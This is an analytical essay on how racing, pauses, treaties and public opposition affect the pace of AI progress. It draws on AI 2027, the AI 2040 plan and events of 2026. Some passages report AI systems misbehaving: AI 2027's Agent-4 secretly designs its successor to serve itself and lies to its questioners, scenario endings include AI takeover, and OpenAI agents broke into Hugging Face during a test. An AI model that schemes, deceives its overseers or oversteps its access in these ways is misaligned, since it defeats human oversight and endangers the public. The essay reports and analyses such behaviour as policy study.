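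Economists expected larger effects on work. Their median forecast was that, if progress was rapid, 55% of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from about 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 by source. Only 5% came from the difference between rapid progress and the other two scenarios. The other 95% came from how much growth could vary at a given level of AI progress. Most of that 95% was each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement between economists about AI's economic effects accounted for 16% of the total variation, and disagreement about the pace of progress accounted for 0.3%. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham's view that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. His *Forecasts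 of AI growth extended* (2025) compares many published estimates.

The 5% share probably understates the importance of pace, because Karger and colleagues had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios to calculate it. Based on their medians, treating all three scenarios separately would raise the share to about 9%. Economists also gave the rapid scenario only a 14% chance, and an unlikely scenario adds little to the total uncertainty. Someone who gave rapid progress a 50% chance would attribute more of the uncertainty to pace, but it would still be a minor part because the gap is only 1.3 points.

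There are also reasons to doubt the economists' forecasts. The survey prominently displayed historical growth rates, which may have kept forecasts close to the past. Few living economists have studied an economy in which machines can do most jobs, and the economists surveyed were less certain when they considered one. Under rapid progress, the median economist put the 90th percentile for growth in the late 2040s at 7%. The AI experts put it at 9.3%, and some individual forecasts were above 10%.

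Most of the survey also predates the rapid capability gains of 2026. A separate panel that answered in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely than these respondents did, but made similar economic forecasts.

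## How decisions to race, slow down or pause change the pace

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey had to take the pace of AI progress as given. In reality, companies and governments choose part of it. A developer can stop a training run, keep a new model away from its own researchers or give more of its computing power to customers. If a company works at full speed for nine months of the year and at a quarter of that speed for the other three, it makes

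9 + 3 × ¼ = 9.75

months of progress. The pace is endogenous if events in the scenario cause the three slow months. Often the cause is progress itself, as when a model does something alarming and the people in charge have to decide whether to carry on.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* splits into two endings when the Oversight Committee votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. In both, the evidence against Agent-4 is equally inconclusive and DeepCent is equally close behind. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would switch the ending.

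| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's response | Quick fixes that hide the warning signs | Shuts down Agent-4 and trains a more transparent model |
| Progress multiplier just after the vote | About 70 | About 20 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Public release of superhuman AI | Mid-2028 | May 2028 |
| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small committee controls superintelligence, and most people prosper |

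In the race ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. China falls three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because the United States is winning.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them telling contradictory lies. The new model, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead by making this change. To restore it, the President shuts down the advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. By February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing Chinese progress by 40%.

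The vote to slow down delays superintelligence by only four months, and the public gets superhuman AI no later than in the race ending. The delay helps because OpenBrain uses it to change how its models reason and to find a training method that works. Waiting alone would not have made Agent-4 any safer. In April, some researchers still beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

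The comparison isn't evidence that a real slowdown would work. The writers started with the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They say they would choose the slowdown over the race, but they don't recommend it as a plan.

### Why close rivals take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to explain why a developer might cut precautions it would prefer to keep. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. The *enmity*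 *e* is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team has to go just below *s* − Δ, so that is roughly what it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It has no reason to overtake as long as

*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

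The leader can therefore stay in front with a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8, but a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.2. If a leader ahead by 0.1 chose a safety level of 0.6, its rival could win with a safety level of about 0.5. The rival's expected payoff would then be about 0.5, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so the leader would have to cut its precautions to stay in front.

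| Lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

More competitors make a close race more likely. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. *AI 2027* may therefore have been optimistic in giving OpenBrain a comfortable lead over other American companies. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells the story with two American rivals only a month behind, which seemed closer to the situation at the start of 2026.

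The result depends heavily on the assumption that being first matters a great deal. In the model, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that short leads matter little corresponds to low enmity, because a team that comes second loses little. At an enmity of 0.1, even a lead of 0.1 allows complete safety. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. But if customers refuse to buy an AI system that deceives them, a company may have to make it safer to compete.

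Another assumption is that teams can't make binding agreements. Without such an agreement, knowing more about a rival makes the race more dangerous. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster falls from 67% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

### A slowdown that lasts until 2040

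The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and also called "Plan A", relies on such an agreement. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander describes how the agreement works. Only a few companies design or make advanced AI chips, so the two governments can control where new ones go. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country then moves its chips to data centres that the other can inspect.

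| Period | Limit on AI progress |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The two countries agree to control chips, and new training stops for a time |
| Early 2030s | Training resumes under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Progress pauses at about the level of the best human experts, and these systems work on alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments give aligned AI control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

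Under Plan A, companies have to share their research, but *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the group's advice against publishing the most advanced models, because a secret project could use them.

The plan also limits how slowly the world can go. The nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and a treaty on AI might not last much longer. A country could use the missing 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous system in a little over a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also make such systems easier to train in secret. The AI Futures Project therefore wants to use the time before the agreement fails for alignment research.

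Even with slower capability progress, the economy would roughly double every year, as Rodriguez and Cox point out in their summary. In Plan A, two governments deliberately hold capability back while existing systems spread and transform production. The growth forecast still depends on very fast diffusion, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

Davidson's main objection, in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, is that the plan pauses software while computing power keeps growing. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 another 100 times as much. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed, an explosion that would once have taken a year would take

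365 / 5² ≈ 15 days in 2033, or 365 / 5⁴ ≈ 0.6 days in 2040

The plan would enforce the agreement through *mutually assured compute destruction*. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and Chinese ones would be in Canada, within easy reach of the United States. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return, and both countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that prevents attacks under nuclear deterrence would here discourage each country from enforcing the agreement.

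Davidson would start by freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas persuading them to destroy chips they had already built would be very hard. But software is easier to steal than hardware, and larger models that reason in readable English may be safer than small, efficient ones that don't. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but supports the basic case for slowing down.

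Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the governments. Suppose China wants to ban an algorithm that an American company considers harmless. Each country could cripple the other's economy, but they would have no court or vote to settle the matter first. This seems a serious gap, since ordinary disagreements would be far more common than cheating.

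The plan also assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, although other countries act in their own interests. The AI Futures Project itself expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies. Plan A can therefore help work out what a slowdown would require, but it does not estimate how likely one is.

### Rules for American companies

An international agreement could take years, so the AI Futures Project also proposed rules that the United States could adopt alone. *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options, which the group developed in less than a week and calls tentative.

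| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers |
| Computing quotas | At least 70% of computing power serves customers and 25% goes to safety research |
| Older models for AI research | Companies automate research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Limit on risk | Independent assessors cap the chance of an existential catastrophe |

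The quotas would leave about 5% for making models more capable. Since auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish nearly all the results and code from their safety quota. A company that used its safety quota to improve its models would be paying for work that benefits its competitors.

These rules would slow capability growth while encouraging diffusion. A company that can't use its computing power for training has a reason to find more customers. Under the nine-month rule, the public could be using a model before the company's researchers could use it to build the next one. The reverse happens in *AI 2027*. The think tank IFP similarly wants to manage automated AI research while slowing the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

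The nine-month rule would also delay progress little if the diffusion-first side is right that AI barely speeds up AI research, because using an older model would then make little difference. But if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, the rule would slow that process a lot. People on both sides of the disagreement about self-improvement could therefore accept the rule.

The limit on risk is the group's preferred option, because it would slow companies only when there was a danger. But the group's example allows each company a risk of about 1% a month. For three companies over a year, that adds up to

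1 − 0.99³⁶ ≈ 30%

The group thinks that going at full speed could be even worse, and gives a 75% chance of an AI takeover as an example. But few legislators would vote for a law that openly permitted a 30% chance of catastrophe, and assessors have no established way to measure such a risk to within a percentage point.

If the United States slowed down alone, its lead could shrink, which in the race model makes everyone less careful. The AI Futures Project replies that China would slow down too, because its companies would have less capable American models to copy or steal. China would slow down for this reason only to the extent that its progress depends on American models.

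### What companies and the government did in 2026

A decision to race, slow down or pause can apply to training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it to the public. Only decisions about training and internal use directly affect capability pace. A limit on release mainly slows diffusion, since the company can keep using the model to build the next one.

| Decision | Training | Internal use | Public release |
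|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause commitments, February | No immediate change | No immediate change | No immediate change |
| US export-control order, 12 June to 1 July | No known pause | Possible limits on foreign staff | Anthropic withdraws its two top models |
| OpenAI's pauses, August | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run on hold | Some activities stop | No direct limit |
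| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October | Stops for the most capable models | Evaluations stop | No direct limit |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No known pause for this reason | Unknown | Planned October release cancelled |

Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause made a future pause less certain, though it didn't by itself speed up any training run. The commitment was a promise to stop even if competitors didn't. In the race model, a company with a close rival would find such a promise hard to keep. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement's organisers cited the decision as a reason for their criticism.

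The export-control order shows how abruptly a government can stop a release. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* reports that three days after Claude Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using it. Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough, so it withdrew the model for everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, which only a small group could use. Taken literally, it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees too, which could have slowed research. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that both models returned on 1 July.

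Customers lost access for 19 days, but there is no sign that Anthropic stopped developing new models. A release ban can free computing power for research because the company has fewer customers to serve, but a long ban would cut the revenue that pays for training. This matters for policy because, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of advanced models without specifying its criteria.

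OpenAI's pauses reached further into development. In July it stopped internal access to a model built for long tasks after finding failures that its tests had missed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also delayed a significant number of other computing jobs until it could move them to safer systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

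OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It restarted after 11 days and now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total. If OpenAI's time horizon doubles every four months, stopping all progress for 25 days would make the horizon about 13% shorter than it would otherwise have been. The pauses themselves probably slowed progress less than that, because other work continued, but holding back the largest run may have slowed it more. Either way, the effect is far smaller than that of the ten-year delay in Plan A.

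OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra mainly affected the public. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says the model fell short of the company's alignment standards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer for a better model, while the company could still learn from the shelved one.

These events are evidence against the simplest version of the race story, in which no company dares to stop while rivals are close. OpenAI stopped twice without a treaty or a government committee. But both pauses were short, and a company that can't contain its own models has selfish reasons to fix the problem. They are weak evidence about whether OpenAI would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the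 pace of AI innovation.

### What forecasts that assume no slowdown can tell a reader

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* assumes that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government can use such forecasts to estimate how long it has to act if nobody else does, and to help judge what a pause would achieve. If a dangerous system is a year away, a six-month pause increases the time to prepare by half.

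But they don't give the probability that the system will arrive by a certain date. A reader who wants it also has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last. In *AI 2040*, decisions about slowing down move the arrival of superintelligence by ten years, more than many disagreements about the technology do.

Simply multiplying the forecast by the chance of no slowdown can also mislead, because fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. At full speed, AI reaches some milestone by 2028 with a probability of 80% in the fast world and 20% in the slow one, so the full-speed forecast is 50%. Now suppose people pause for long enough to miss the date in half of the fast cases but only a tenth of the slow ones. The actual probability is

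½ × (0.5 × 80%) + ½ × (0.9 × 20%) = 29%

A pause disproportionately removes cases in which AI would have arrived early. Multiplying 50% by the average chance of no pause, 70%, gives 35%, but this doesn't account for that effect.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If governments halted frontier training in 2027, a forecast for that year would remain untested. The pauses of 2026 don't excuse a missed forecast, because a few weeks at one company can't explain an error of a year or more. Forecasts would be easier to judge if forecasters said in advance how long a pause must last, and how many companies it must cover, to count as "substantial".

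## How public opposition and regulation feed back on the pace

Voters and courts can slow AI down without any AI company's consent. As AI spreads, people notice its harms and some organise against it. Politicians and judges respond, which slows development or adoption. Fast progress therefore brings on its own slowdown if this process is quick, but if it takes years, AI may change a great deal before any rule takes effect.

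Public opposition and regulation connect the capability and diffusion views, because people usually object to effects they can see. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain still hasn't released Agent-2 or Agent-3 in May 2027, which gives the government "some breathing room" before any jobs disappear. A company can raise capability quickly and provoke little opposition if it automates its own research in secret, but selling AI to every office gives millions of people a reason to form an opinion about it.

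### What people objected to in 2026

American opposition centred on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. Data centres affect even neighbours who have never used a chatbot. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says voters worried most about higher electricity prices. Concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the year, according to a September poll in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026).

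The benefits of data centres were harder to see. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan. When participants heard that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centres were needed. Slow diffusion may strengthen opposition, because a town can face higher bills years before AI improves its hospital. In GO-Science's Augmented Growth scenario, by contrast, public trust is fairly high because AI has already transformed public services.

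Events inside laboratories also caused alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as METR described in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The agents could become a political issue without being adopted outside OpenAI, but only if people found out about them.

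The speed of change itself bothered some voters. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster" and that they had less control over it, rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done.

### Pressure to go faster

Fear of a rival can outweigh public opposition. The White House in *AI 2027* knows that AI is deeply unpopular but believes the US will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing more capable AI. It offers the public job training and unemployment insurance, then concentrates on winning the race. In GO-Science's Take-Off, an arms race speeds up adoption despite mass protests.

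In real politics, Leading the Future, a political network funded by venture capitalists and OpenAI's president, makes the same argument, holding that regulation helps China and that one federal law should override state laws (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes a presidential order on AI as a challenge to voters in Democratic and Republican states alike. Fear of a rival can also change policy sooner than public anger can, because only a few officials need to be persuaded and they can act the same day, while an angry public usually has to wait for an election.

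### How long anger takes to become law in the scenarios

In *AI 2027*, opposition does not visibly slow OpenBrain's progress through September 2027. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. OpenBrain's weaker competitors ask for rules to slow it down, but it already has the President's support. Its progress multiplier still reaches about 50 in September.

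After the leak about Agent-4 in October, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem, and many legislators want to stop its development. But the White House sets up the Oversight Committee without a vote in Congress, by expanding a contract with OpenBrain. *AI 2027* therefore assumes that passing a law takes more than about a year from the first large protest, while an executive response takes less than a month from the leak.

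GO-Science describes public opinion in every scenario, and the strength of the opposition doesn't predict how much people use AI.

| Scenario | Public opinion in 2030 | Adoption score |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Considerable opposition; populist parties campaign against AI | 1 |
| Open Frontier | Mixed | 3 |
| Augmented Growth | Fairly high trust | 4 |
| Transformation Economy | Large protests; AI is the decisive political issue | 5 |
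| Take-Off | Strong hostility in parts of the population; mass protests | 4 |

In Slow Burn, the campaigns deter some organisations from adopting AI and discourage some uses in healthcare, education and criminal justice. They can do this without a new law, because a hospital can drop a chatbot as soon as its managers fear bad publicity. The campaigns affect only adoption, since capability progress slows for other reasons.

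In Transformation Economy, adoption causes the opposition. Mass layoffs begin in 2029 and the scenario describes 2030, so the public has had about a year to get laws passed. GO-Science also excludes any action by the UK government, so public opposition couldn't lead to a new UK law even if the scenario covered more years. It acknowledges that public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led the government to intervene.

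### From electricity bills to local bans

Real events give a rough measure of the delay. In November 2025, Abigail Spanberger won the race for governor of Virginia after arguing that data centres should pay their fair share for electricity, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. A year later, on 3 November 2026, voters across the country decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Opponents of data centres won 40 of them by Mills's count, though Reason reported 39 the day after the vote.

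Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build. Measures that only express opposition don't stop construction by themselves, but some of the others have immediate force. For example, Edgewater, Florida, voted to write a ban into its city charter, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

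Local government was much faster than Congress because a town doesn't need a theory of AI risk to refuse a building. It also doesn't need to worry about China, because the company can build somewhere else.

### Whether AI decided any votes

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on the same day. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who were tough on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Observers disagree about how much AI affected the results.

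| Survey | Result |
|---|---|
| Buchanan's post-election poll: what drove people's vote | 1% chose AI, the lowest of any option |
| NBC poll, October: the country's most important issue | 3% chose AI data centres |
| NBC exit poll: AI and data centres as a factor in the vote | 56% called them crucial or major |

These results can all be accurate. If every voter cared most about the cost of living and second most about data centres, no one would pick data centres as the top issue, but everyone might call them a major factor. The categories also overlap, since a voter angry about an electricity bill could choose either.

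According to Reason, data centres mattered a great deal, but Democrats who emphasised them in advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats little to gain from the issue. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to try such advertisements. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

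Public opposition to AI can affect its pace even if both parties share it. An issue on which they agree can't swing an election, but it still limits what either party will do. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies and data centres among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies.

### From votes to binding rules

Congress was already considering AI bills before the election. On 23 July, representatives proposed the FRONTIER Act, which includes audits and incident reporting for the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed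 a ban on superintelligence. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on the ban or on two other Senate proposals (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026).

The proposals became stronger after the election. In the first week of December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared a revised FRONTIER Act with two new proposals, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Public opposition had evidently changed what politicians would propose, but none of these bills was law by early December.

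Nonprofits and states can sue AI developers without waiting for new laws. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers under California's existing rules on unfair business practices, citing company leaders' warnings about the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Four days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A lawsuit slows development only once a judge issues an order or the company changes its behaviour to avoid one.

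The executive branch moved faster still. President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026). By early December, the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors before the end of the month.

| Event | Later response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia election, November 2025 | Local votes on data centres, 3 November 2026 | 12 months |
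| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Coalition's letter to the Senate, 16 September | About 2 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | California's lawsuit, 16 November | About 4 months |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals, early December | Under 5 months |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | Deadline for hiring auditors, 31 December | About 3 months |

The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next, and legislators would have had several reasons to write MONITOR and SAFE AI. But the pattern resembles *AI 2027*, in which officials act within weeks and Congress doesn't legislate in time.

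Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027. His early count gave Democrats as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. With that many seats, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best opportunity for AI legislation begins right after the midterms and ends with the primaries.

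Even after SAFE AI passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would start in September 2028, 26 months after the Hugging Face break-in. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, they would by then be about 90 times as long as they were at the time of the break-in.

### What each response would slow

The responses act at different points between a data centre and an office that uses AI.

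| Response | What it would mainly slow | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Local limits on data centres | Computing power | In force in some places |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Training | Proposed |
| Public Citizen lawsuit | Training | Filed |
| SAFE AI | Training and release | Draft |
| MONITOR | Release | Proposed |
| FRONTIER, revised | Release | Proposed |
| California lawsuit | Depends on what the court orders | Filed |
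| Pressure on employers and hospitals | Use | No national measure of its effect |

MONITOR would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so the company could still use an unapproved one for research. SAFE AI would go further by placing government evaluators inside companies and letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development altogether. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). The narrower ban would cover something close to the closed loop of self-improvement, which Narayanan considers the better target for regulation.

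None of the federal proposals is mainly about ordinary use, where Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can do most to control AI. SAFE AI comes closest, because it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and developers might respond by restricting what customers can do.

### Whether opposition has changed capability pace

Opposition and regulation could most clearly slow the pace by limiting computing power. Hashim reports that, after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Suppose companies had planned to double their capacity from 100 units to 200 in two years, and the moratoria held back 45% of the increase for that whole period. They would have 155 units, which steady exponential growth would have reached after about 15 months, so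 their computing power would be about nine months behind schedule.

That probably overstates the effect on capability. A moratorium that "affects" a project may only delay it briefly, and companies can build elsewhere. The Information mentions an Nvidia plan to convert old telephone buildings in response to the backlash. Companies can also choose whether research or customers bear the shortage. If they had planned to split the 200 units equally, they could keep 100 for research and leave customers with 55. Opposition to data centres would then slow diffusion but not capability pace, at least until the lost sales reduced research funding.

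There is no sign so far that opposition has slowed capability growth. METR found in November that time horizons were still growing rapidly, though the models it tested had been trained before the vote. OpenAI's pauses stopped some training, but they followed its own security failures, not a law or court order. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts expect AI spending to stay strong in 2027. Large data centres take a long time to build, so the effect of the November votes may not be measurable until companies can compare the capacity they open in 2027 and 2028 with their plans.

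## Why stories of fast progress are told more often and how well they have done

Public pressure on AI companies depends partly on which futures people have heard about, and *AI 2027* is among the best known. Even if such stories get more attention than their evidence warrants, they could still come true.

The evidence that fast stories get more attention is mostly anecdotal. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) says that bold claims are the best way to attract attention in technology, and calls Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "much less hyped" than *AI 2027*. But according to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, three New York Times opinion pieces discussed the essay in depth within a month in 2025. Official scenario sets don't favour fast progress either. Only one of GO-Science's five futures is a take-off, and progress accelerates in only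 one of the OECD's four classes. The imbalance seems to lie mainly in detailed stories with specific dates, written for general readers.

### How detail makes a story convincing

Each detail a writer adds makes a story less probable, because one more thing has to happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

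A reader who finds every step convincing may still think the whole story is likely.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman studied this error, the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The combination can't be more probable, because relations could also have been suspended without an invasion, but the invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect a suspension.

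Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios favour outcomes reached through a series of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways. A story in which each AI model builds a better one has a clear series of steps. Progress could stall because of a war, a chip shortage, a court order or a failed training run, though each may seem unlikely. If ten independent obstacles each have a 7% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 52%, but a story about any one of them is only 7% likely.

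The AI critic Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, tries to correct for vivid detail by multiplying probabilities. Marcus supposes that the story needs eight independent developments with a 5% chance each, which gives it a chance of about 4 in 100 billion. This overcorrects, because the steps aren't independent. If AI does speed up AI research, several later developments become much more likely. In the ten-step example, if the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other nine has a 97% chance once the first has happened, the whole story has a 61% chance.

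A scenario's warning can also be right even if its details are wrong. Lifland told AXRP that the team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the specific goals that the AI systems in *AI 2027* develop, but systems with other unwanted goals could be just as dangerous. The conjunction fallacy is therefore a good reason to doubt that events will follow the scenario closely, but a much weaker reason to doubt that fast progress could end badly. A slow scenario with as many details would be just as improbable.

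### Experiments on imagining the future

People also tend to think an event is more likely after they have imagined it. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe an experiment on the 1976 American presidential election. Participants who imagined Gerald Ford winning thought a Ford victory more likely than those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning, although the exercise gave neither group any new information about the election.

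Experts' decisions can shift in a similar way. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long‐range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues report three field experiments. Using several scenarios did not change experts' confidence overall, but they came to favour an investment more if it was useful in a scenario they had worked with, and less if it wasn't. By the same reasoning, an official who reads only about a take-off may overvalue policies that help in one, and an official who reads only about slow adoption may undervalue them.

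MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* cautions that experiments of this kind are few and have conflicting results. None of the experiments described here used AI scenarios, so they can't show how much *AI 2027* changed its readers' estimates.

### Who writes dated scenarios

Fast progress is easier to turn into a plot than slow diffusion. In *AI 2027*, ten people have to decide what to do about a suspicious AI system while a rival is two months behind. A story about diffusion has thousands of managers making separate purchases with no deadline. Marcus complains that *AI 2027* switches to political scenes, such as the President's briefing on Agent-3, to cover gaps in its account of how the technology advances. This is a reasonable criticism of the main story, but Marcus calls the appendix on superhuman coding thoughtful. He thinks it shows that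 such coding could arrive in 2027, but not that it will.

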